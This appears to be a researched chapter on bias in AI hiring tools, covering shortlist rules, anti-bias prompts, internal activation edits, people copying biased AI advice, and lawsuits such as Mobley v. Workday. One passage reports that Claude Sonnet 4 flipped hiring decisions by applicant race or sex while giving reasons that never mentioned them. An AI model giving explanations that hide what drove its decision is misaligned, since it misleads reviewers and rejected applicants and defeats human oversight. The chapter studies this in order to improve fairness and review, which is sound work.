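A balanced shortlist can still lead to unbalanced hiring, even if the manager who makes the final choice is unbiased. In the example with fair scores, the screening scores of the five men on the equal shortlist average 1.86 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.45 for the five women, because the women had fewer rivals for their places.

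The effect of the equal-shortlist constraint depends on the correlation between the screener's scores and the manager's, which Parasurama and Ipeirotis call θ. On average, the manager will rate the shortlisted men 0.41 × θ higher than the shortlisted women. If θ is 0, she rates both groups equally and women can expect half the jobs. If θ is 1 and she has one vacancy, she hires the person with the highest screening score in the whole pool. That person would be on the shortlist with or without the constraint, so the chance that she hires a woman stays at 30%.

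Equal shortlists lead to equal hiring when the screener and the manager judge independently, the two groups are equally able, the manager treats them alike, and the screener predicts the manager's opinion equally well for both. If its predictions are less accurate for women, the women on the shortlist will impress the manager less than the men do.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated θ from records of 799,108 applicants to 3,608 jobs. They trained one model to predict whom recruiters advanced and another to predict whom managers advanced. The average correlation between the two was 0.43. It was higher in finance (0.49) and engineering (0.45) than in legal and public-relations jobs (0.35), possibly because a résumé gives clearer evidence of technical skills.

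In a further simulation, shortlists had equal numbers of men and women for jobs where women were a minority of applicants. Across these jobs, women made up 31% of applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of hires. In engineering, the figures were 23%, 50% and 36%. The constraint raised the share of women hired most in engineering, but that share was still the lowest.

The researchers produced these figures by putting each job's estimates into their own model of hiring, so the figures illustrate the theory but don't test it against observed hires. Both sets of scores came from résumés and job details, and left out whatever a manager learns by talking to a candidate. The real correlation may be lower, in which case an equal shortlist would work better than the simulation suggests.

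Parasurama and Ipeirotis suggest instead shortlisting equal numbers of men and women whom the manager is likely to rate about equally. In further simulations, this led to the highest share of women hired among the seven methods they compared, with little loss of quality. However, they had to generate the quality scores artificially. Shortlisting men and women in proportion to their numbers in the pool slightly reduced the share of women, because recruiters at these companies already advanced women at a higher rate than men.

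*Hiring with Algorithmic Fairness Constraints* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2023), an earlier version of the work, describes how Facebook gave its recruiters extra points for "diverse" hires. Managers had no such incentive, and many of the candidates did not get an offer, so recruiters went back to their usual methods. Bias among the managers could explain the lower hire rate, but the rate doesn't prove bias, since the same pattern can arise without it.

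A shortlist rule can do more good if the manager is biased. The 2023 paper cites theoretical work by Kleinberg and Raghavan showing that the Rooney Rule can then improve both minority hiring and the quality of hires. It also cites Fershtman and Pavan's finding that such policies can backfire when evaluators judge minority candidates less precisely.

### Telling a language model to be fair

An employer that screens with a language model usually can't retrain it, so it may just tell the model not to discriminate. Gerszberg and colleagues tried two prompts meant to reduce gender bias, and neither consistently produced less bias than the ordinary prompt. The prompts worked best on pay, where the bias favoured men, but even there they did not remove it.

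Other researchers had better results in simple tests, but Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that the improvement did not hold under more realistic conditions. They gave models 111 real résumés from information technology, changing only the names and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on equal opportunity. In the realistic version, they added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page.

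The table gives the racial gap in interview rates for four open models, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers favour Black applicants. The last column shows the effect of editing the model's internal activity.

| Model | Simple prompt | With details about Meta | With details and the internal edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
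| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |

Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of about 1 point or less in the simple test and between 6.6 and 8.9 points with Meta's details. All substantial gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The gaps were similar after the researchers deleted language about diversity from the text of Meta's careers page, which suggests that this language didn't cause them.

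Asking for a short explanation before the answer reduced the racial gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates increased it again. With the explanations, GPT-4o still favoured Black applicants by an average of 3.9 points, so Karvonen and Marks's claim that the explanations eliminated the bias is slightly too strong.

All these models are now old, and newer ones may react differently to company details. But the effect of an anti-bias instruction can still depend on the rest of the prompt, so an employer has to test the instruction together with its own company description and selection rules.

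### Editing race and sex inside the model

A developer can try to remove information about race while the model is running, instead of asking the model to ignore it. Karvonen and Marks first found directions for race and sex inside each model using short, artificial texts about people of each race and sex, much as Fuentes and Mueller did for expertise.

They then corrected the model's activity v at every layer and for every piece of text:

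v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

Here u is the race direction, scaled to length 1, ⟨v, u⟩ is how far the activity v lies along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If texts about white people average 3 along this direction and texts about Black people average 1, the edit sets every applicant's value to 2. It doesn't change the parts of the activity at right angles to this direction.

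Averaged over the four instructions, the remaining gaps were below 2.5 points in every setting, but individual instructions still produced larger gaps. With one of them, the edited Gemma 3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points. The edit also worked when names gave no clue and the résumé instead mentioned an alumni group at the historically Black institutions Howard or Morehouse, or at Georgetown or Emory. It therefore does more than simple redaction, which would have left the college in place.

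The edit also changed how strict some models were. With Meta's details, Gemma 3 12B had accepted 48% of white applicants and 59% of Black ones, but after the edit it accepted 67% overall. Mistral's overall rate fell to 33%, slightly below its previous rate for white applicants. An employer would therefore need to reset its pass mark. It would also need to check whether the edited model still picked the better candidate. Karvonen and Marks did not test this, but they did test general knowledge, where scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

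Making this correction requires access to the model's internal activity, so most employers that rent a commercial model cannot do it. The experiment covered only two racial groups and two sexes, and did not cover age or disability.

Results from related work are mixed. Karvonen and Marks cite a study by Nguyen and Tan, who removed race from two smaller models. This roughly halved the bias but worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applied a similar method to dialect in six models. The method did better than the alternatives on every bias measure, but it reduced one measure by only 7% to 21%. That study did not involve hiring, and neither result is a direct replication. Fuentes and Mueller, who used some of the same résumés, conclude that behavioural tests often underestimate the distinctions a model makes internally. A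 small gap after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the model no longer represents race.

### People who follow biased advice

Employers often rely on human review to catch any remaining bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested whether people correct a biased screener or copy it. They recruited 575 people online, 528 of whom provided usable data, and gave each person four minutes for each of four hiring decisions. For each job, participants chose three of five résumés. Of the four equally qualified candidates, two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Names and memberships of student or cultural groups indicated the candidates' race.

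Participants made their first choice without advice. For the other three, they saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had set these to be neutral, moderately biased or completely biased. Because participants had to choose three people, an attentive participant always took two from one group and one from the other. The table shows the estimated probability of choosing two white candidates, based on 1,526 decisions.

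| Whom the AI recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no AI) | 49% | 41% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% | 54% |
| White candidates about three quarters of the time | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| The other group about three quarters of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

People followed moderately biased advice almost exactly, and resisted only a little when the advice was completely biased. The direction of the bias made little difference. The researchers argue in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, published by Brookings, that policies requiring a human in the loop do not solve this problem.

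The four serious candidates in the experiment were equally good, so following the AI's advice never meant choosing a worse person, and participants may reasonably have used it to break a tie. The AI also never recommended the unqualified candidate. The results therefore don't show whether people would follow an AI that passed over someone clearly better. But many candidates near a cut-off are about equally good, and a bias can decide which of them get through.

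Also, most participants were not recruiters, and the researchers excluded the 15% of original decisions in which participants chose the unqualified candidate. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), they used a laboratory experiment because real hiring data are hard to obtain.

### What made people less compliant

Some participants took an implicit association test before looking at any résumés. The test has people sort words and pictures as quickly as they can, and their reaction times indicate how strongly they associate a racial group with high or low status. Taking the test first shifted choices by about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The order of the tasks had a significant overall effect that depended on the job's status, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. Participants'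 test scores did not help predict their choices, so if the effect is real, it may come from being reminded of stereotypes.

People who considered the advice unimportant were only partly protected from its bias. When its extreme bias matched a common stereotype, such as favouring white candidates for high-status jobs, they changed their choices by an average of 4%. When the bias went against the stereotype, their choices changed by 49%, perhaps because they recognised only the familiar kind of discrimination. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

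### How much control recruiters believe they have

In the interviews by Surati and colleagues, recruiters described similar habits in real work. One said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of candidates whom an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control, because she was responsible for the outcome and the bot did only what she told it to. Another compared her screening tool to a filter that saved her time, and said she didn't need to double-check whom it removed.

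The software also influenced what recruiters looked for. A recruitment director said his team used an AI-written scoring guide without noticing that the seventh item did not belong. They discovered the mistake only after the interviews, when they had to score candidates on something nobody had asked about. A reviewer who uses the same guide as the software will tend to repeat its errors.

Review may also become harder as recruiters lose practice. One junior recruiter worried that she would become unable to do her job without ChatGPT. Others felt they had little choice about using AI, because their company had made it a goal or applicants were using it too. Several had stopped trusting polished résumés and relied more on instinct or "culture fit", which can bring human bias back into the decision.

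An independent recommendation from the software can also correct a person's judgement. One executive had been reluctant to hire an applicant whom a member of her team already knew. She changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who then did well on a take-home assessment.

The interviews can't show how common these habits are, but they suggest that a recruiter's sense of control is poor evidence that anyone has checked the software carefully.

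### Catching a wrong rejection

A reviewer who sees only the shortlist can remove a weak candidate but can't restore a strong one that the filter rejected. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Resume Builder in which only 21% of companies said they reject applicants without human review, but that figure doesn't show how many rejected applications reviewers open.

The employer therefore has to have a person review some of the rejected applications. Suppose an agent rejects 950 of 1,000 applicants and is wrong about 19 of them, or 2%. A random sample of 50 rejected files has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the 19. The employer needs to sample about 140 files for a 95% chance, which would take almost 12 hours at five minutes per file.

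Reviewers can find more mistakes in the same time by concentrating on where mistakes are most likely, such as scores just below the cut-off and files that a single rule removed. By checking everyone rejected for an employment gap, they would find the office manager from the earlier example. Part of the sample should still be random, because otherwise they will miss mistakes of a kind nobody expected.

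The reviewer should judge each file before seeing the software's decision. Surati and colleagues suggest that recruiters write down their own reasons first, although they did not test this. The employer could also mix in some accepted files, unlabelled, because knowing that the software rejected every file in the pile may influence the reviewer's judgement in the same way as a recommendation.

A model's written explanation does little to help a reviewer detect bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed. Its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. It recommended one candidate, named Tamika Williams, on the stated grounds that her 20 years of experience and engineering degree outweighed a military background. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly on the stated grounds that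 the experience was mostly military. Either explanation would look reasonable to a reviewer who saw only that one.

A reviewer can learn how a detail affects the decision by changing it and running the application again, as in a paired-résumé test. For a rule-based filter, the reviewer needs to know which rule rejected the applicant. Neither method shows whether the filter rejects some groups more often across all applicants for a job, so the reviewer also needs each group's rejection rate.

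Reviewers need enough time to read the files and the authority to reverse a decision. If a company rewards them only for filling jobs quickly, they have little reason to reopen a closed file. Reviewers can also be wrong, so the employer should interview some of the applicants they reinstate and record how those it hires perform.

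## What the law requires and who answers for the agent

American employers are as responsible for a screening agent's decisions as for a recruiter's. A rejected applicant can sue for disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate impact is usually the more practical claim when software did the screening, because the applicant doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

### How a disparate impact claim proceeds

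The Supreme Court recognised the claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a company that required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests. Congress wrote the procedure into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991:

1. The applicant identifies a specific practice and shows that it causes a substantial disparity.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
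3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer's purpose with less disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt.

An applicant can challenge a biased screening stage even if the employer ends up with a diverse group of hires. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates passed a state agency's written exam at about 68% of the white rate, but the agency then promoted a larger share of its Black candidates than of its white ones. The Supreme Court held that the promotion results did not excuse the gap in exam pass rates.

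A proxy objective causes the most trouble at the second step. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), a company defended its tests by showing that scores correlated with supervisors' rankings of its workers. The Supreme Court found this inadequate, partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging. The study also covered experienced, mostly white workers, while the company gave the tests to new applicants. These two flaws are essentially the problems of biased ratings and selective labels.

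A model that predicts past hiring is even harder to defend, because its accuracy shows only that it matches recruiters' decisions, as the St George's program matched those of its selection panel. The employer would need separate evidence that applicants with high scores do the job better.

An employer that predicts actual performance is in a stronger legal position. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst warned that courts might accept almost any model that accurately predicts a legitimate job-related trait. The dispute would then be mainly about which trait the employer chose to predict.

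The search for an alternative can include a different target as well as a different model. In the health-care study, changing only the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. An applicant would need access to the developer's data to make a similar comparison for a hiring model.

Age claims are easier for employers to defeat. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, an employer can defend a practice by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The employer doesn't have to show business necessity or adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

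### Derek Mobley's claims

The leading American case on screening software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized his allegations in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's platform and was rejected every time, although he was qualified. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there.

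Mobley alleges that Workday's software learned from biased data and that its assessments disadvantage people with mental health conditions. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. In July 2024 she allowed the disparate impact claims based on race, age and disability to proceed.

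At that stage, a judge must assume the factual allegations are true and decide only whether they make a plausible claim. Lin inferred a disparity partly from Mobley's record of rejections, which would be weak evidence at trial. If each employer rejected 97% of applicants and the decisions were independent, about 5% of people who applied for 100 jobs would be rejected every time even without discrimination.

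### Suing the vendor as the employers' agent

Workday argued that the discrimination laws did not cover it because it only supplied software. But those laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Lin ruled that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants or recommending whom to advance.

At the hearing, Lin had asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly built a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that without agency liability, nobody would be liable in such a case.

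She contrasted Workday's alleged role with that of a company that sells spreadsheets. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has not taken part in the decision. On this reasoning, a vendor might escape liability if its software only applies an employer's rule against employment gaps, but it is much more exposed if its model scores applicants by criteria it has learned. The employer can be liable in both cases because it keeps its own duties when it hires a vendor.

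Lin rejected Mobley's theory that Workday was an employment agency, because the company did not find candidates for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that software has a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending that effect. Mobley can ask to restore those claims if he finds evidence of intent.

### A collective of older applicants

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other people who might want to join the age claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers applicants aged 40 and over who applied through Workday from September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". This means that:

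- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application;
- the result was not a recommendation to hire; and
- the employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin left open whether a rating below "strong" counts as denying a recommendation.

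Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that period, and that hundreds of millions of people might join. The 1.1 billion figure includes every rejection through the platform, whether or not it involved AI. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep applicants from learning about the case. In July 2025 she expanded the group to include people scored or ranked by HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired.

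Lin's decision was preliminary, and the test was easy to meet. She accepted that the software's effects might vary between employers, but held that applicants could use statistics to prove the net effect of a common system. This creates a difficulty for both sides, because pooling all the jobs could hide a disparity, as it did in the Pymetrics data, while examining each job separately makes it harder to argue that the applicants share one claim.

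### The 2026 rulings

On March 6, 2026, Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law. HR Dive (2026) reports that federal appeals courts for the 7th and 11th Circuits, which include Illinois and Florida, have held that only existing employees can bring such claims. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Lin refused in July to let Workday appeal immediately. A higher court could later reverse the ruling and remove the federal age claim.

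A ruling on May 29 made the case harder to prove. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday does not have to hand over its bias-testing data. Workday had told the court that its lawyers selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected it. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler also found that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled its customers' applicant data. Some of those customers had responded to the plaintiffs' subpoenas by telling them to ask Workday instead.

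This is difficult for applicants, who need selection rates to prove a disparity and the model's data to find an alternative. It also gives companies a reason to run bias tests through their lawyers, which can keep the results from applicants the software rejected.

On June 22, Lin let the plaintiffs add claims under California's employment discrimination law, even though some of the plaintiffs live outside the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she found a sufficient connection to the state because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Under that law, a vendor is directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customer is liable.

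Lin also allowed a disability claim based on proxy features. One plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, alleges that screening software can infer illness from medical leave or work patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. A filter on employment gaps could raise the same issue. Lin dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was liable because it used the tools in its own hiring, neither of which the plaintiffs had permission to add.

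### Workday's defence

Workday denies the allegations. It told HR Dive that its tools "don't make hiring decisions", that customers keep full control, and that its technology considers qualifications, not protected traits. The last point does not answer a disparate impact claim based on proxy features.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to certify wider classes of applicants over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company makes several arguments:

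- For most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them at all.
- The disputed features came from two companies, learned from different data, and work differently depending on each customer's settings.
- Each employer decides whom to reject, so a court would have to examine Workday's role job by job.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

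The last point, if correct, is serious because disparity and causation are both part of the applicants' first step. Lin had earlier suggested estimating age from graduation years, so graduation years might help detect age discrimination even though they can also help software discriminate.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence whether or not an employer had turned on a disputed feature (112 had and nearly 500 had not). This undermines any inference of bias from rejections alone, but it doesn't show that the features are fair. Most applications fail at any employer, so a useful comparison would need the success rates of older and younger applicants in both groups of employers.

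The hearing on both requests is set for March 9, 2027. If Lin grants them, applicants could still sue individually, though few could afford the statistical work. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, and the court in this case has not yet considered whether the software's scores are job-related.

### Eightfold and credit-reporting law

A lawsuit filed in California in January 2026 against Eightfold AI, another recruiting software company, alleges that the company compiled reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent, using unverified information from third parties, and ranked the applicants by "likelihood of success", according to HR Dive. Eightfold has denied scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide.

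The plaintiffs rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and a similar California law. Besides credit scores, the federal act covers reports on a person's character or personal characteristics that a reporting agency supplies to employers. Before rejecting an applicant because of such a report, an employer must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. The applicant can then dispute errors with the agency.

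If a court decides that Eightfold's scores are reports of this kind, applicants could see and challenge information that employers now seldom show them, without having to prove that the software disadvantaged a protected group. The office manager from the earlier example could correct a record that left out nine years of work. Accurate information about her eight-month gap could still count against her, because the act gives her no right to be scored against a better target.

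### Federal retreat and state rules

Federal agencies have largely withdrawn from disparate impact enforcement. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, supported Mobley in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the EEOC cited its own guidance on AI and adverse impact, which it later deleted. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority, part of what Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* calls a "fractured legal landscape". In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that the EEOC planned to close its pending disparate impact complaints.

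An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still bring these claims themselves. But they have lost an agency that could investigate at public expense and demand records before a lawsuit began.

Several states have moved in the opposite direction:

- **California** has applied its employment discrimination rules explicitly to automated decision systems since October 1, 2025. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias.
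- **New Jersey** adopted detailed disparate impact rules on December 15, 2025, which cover automated hiring tools.
- **Illinois** has prohibited employers since January 1, 2026 from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, or from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected trait. Employers must also tell people when they use AI in hiring decisions.
- **Colorado** passed a law in 2024 that requires employers to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI. Legislators postponed it from February to June 30, 2026, and in March HR Dive still gave the end of June as its starting date.

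Connecticut employers have been unable to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 1, 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

California's approach conflicts with the incentive that the ruling on Workday's test data creates. An employer that wants credit for testing has to reveal at least some of the results. If it keeps them privileged, it may have little evidence that it took care.

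### Recruitment under European law

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The developer must manage risks, check training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The employer must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants about its use.

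The Act also requires that human overseers be able to recognise their own tendency to over-rely on the software. Wilson, Sim and colleagues found this tendency in people who followed biased recommendations, although awareness alone may not overcome it.

These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest, so employers need to check the amended text before relying on the original date. A separate ban on most software that infers emotions at work has applied since February 2025.

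Other European laws don't depend on that timetable. EU law already prohibits indirect discrimination, which closely resembles disparate impact. The General Data Protection Regulation also restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are made solely by software. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, about a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can be such a decision if another company relies heavily on the score. A vendor whose score largely determines who gets an interview could therefore be responsible even if the employer formally makes the choice, much as in Lin's ruling on agents.

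### When a correction becomes disparate treatment

An American employer that finds a disparity can also face a lawsuit for correcting it. If it advances a woman because she is a woman, a man who loses his place can claim disparate treatment. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof. The same law protects white and male applicants from a language model that scores them lower because of their names, as some newer models did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

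The central case on correction is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave 118 firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. No Black candidates would have received promotions based on the results. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit, and 18 firefighters, 17 white and one Hispanic, sued.

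The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. It held that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" that using them would make it liable for disparate impact. A large disparity was not enough without strong evidence that the exams were not job-related or that the city had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative.

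The evidence an employer would need to justify a correction would also help rejected applicants sue over the original decisions.

The majority also wrote that before using a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Legal scholars disagree about what this means for software. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that correcting an algorithm's results after the fact raises the same problem as New Haven's decision, so developers should build in fairness from the start. Pauline Kim replies in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that *Ricci* does not stop an employer from auditing a system already in use and changing it for future applicants. The firefighters had already studied for and taken a particular exam, while future applicants have no results to lose.

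Kim's reading fits the facts of *Ricci* better, but the Supreme Court has not considered it in a case about hiring software. In 1991, Congress set a firmer limit by prohibiting employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Pymetrics' games probably count as tests, but it is less certain that a score based on a résumé does.

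The table applies these rules to the main corrections. Most of its entries are interpretations, because courts have not ruled on those points for screening software.

| Correction | Likely position in the United States |
|---|---|
| Measuring selection rates by group | Generally lawful, since it changes nobody's result |
| Replacing a poor target or removing a proxy feature for all future applicants | The safest change, because everyone still faces the same rule |
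| Choosing the less discriminatory of two equally valid models before use | Probably lawful, though the employer has considered group outcomes |
| Rescoring current applicants after seeing the results by race | Closest to *Ricci*, so the employer needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable |
| Reserving half a shortlist for women | Risky, because sex decides who gets some of the places |
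| Using a lower cut-off for one race or sex | Prohibited for employment tests |

The separate cut-offs that Rambachan and colleagues recommend are therefore among the hardest corrections to defend legally, even when the employer knows the exact size of the bias. A better target is the easiest to defend, because an employer that replaces biased ratings with a sound measure of the work can justify the change as an improvement in validity for every applicant, regardless of its effect on selection rates.
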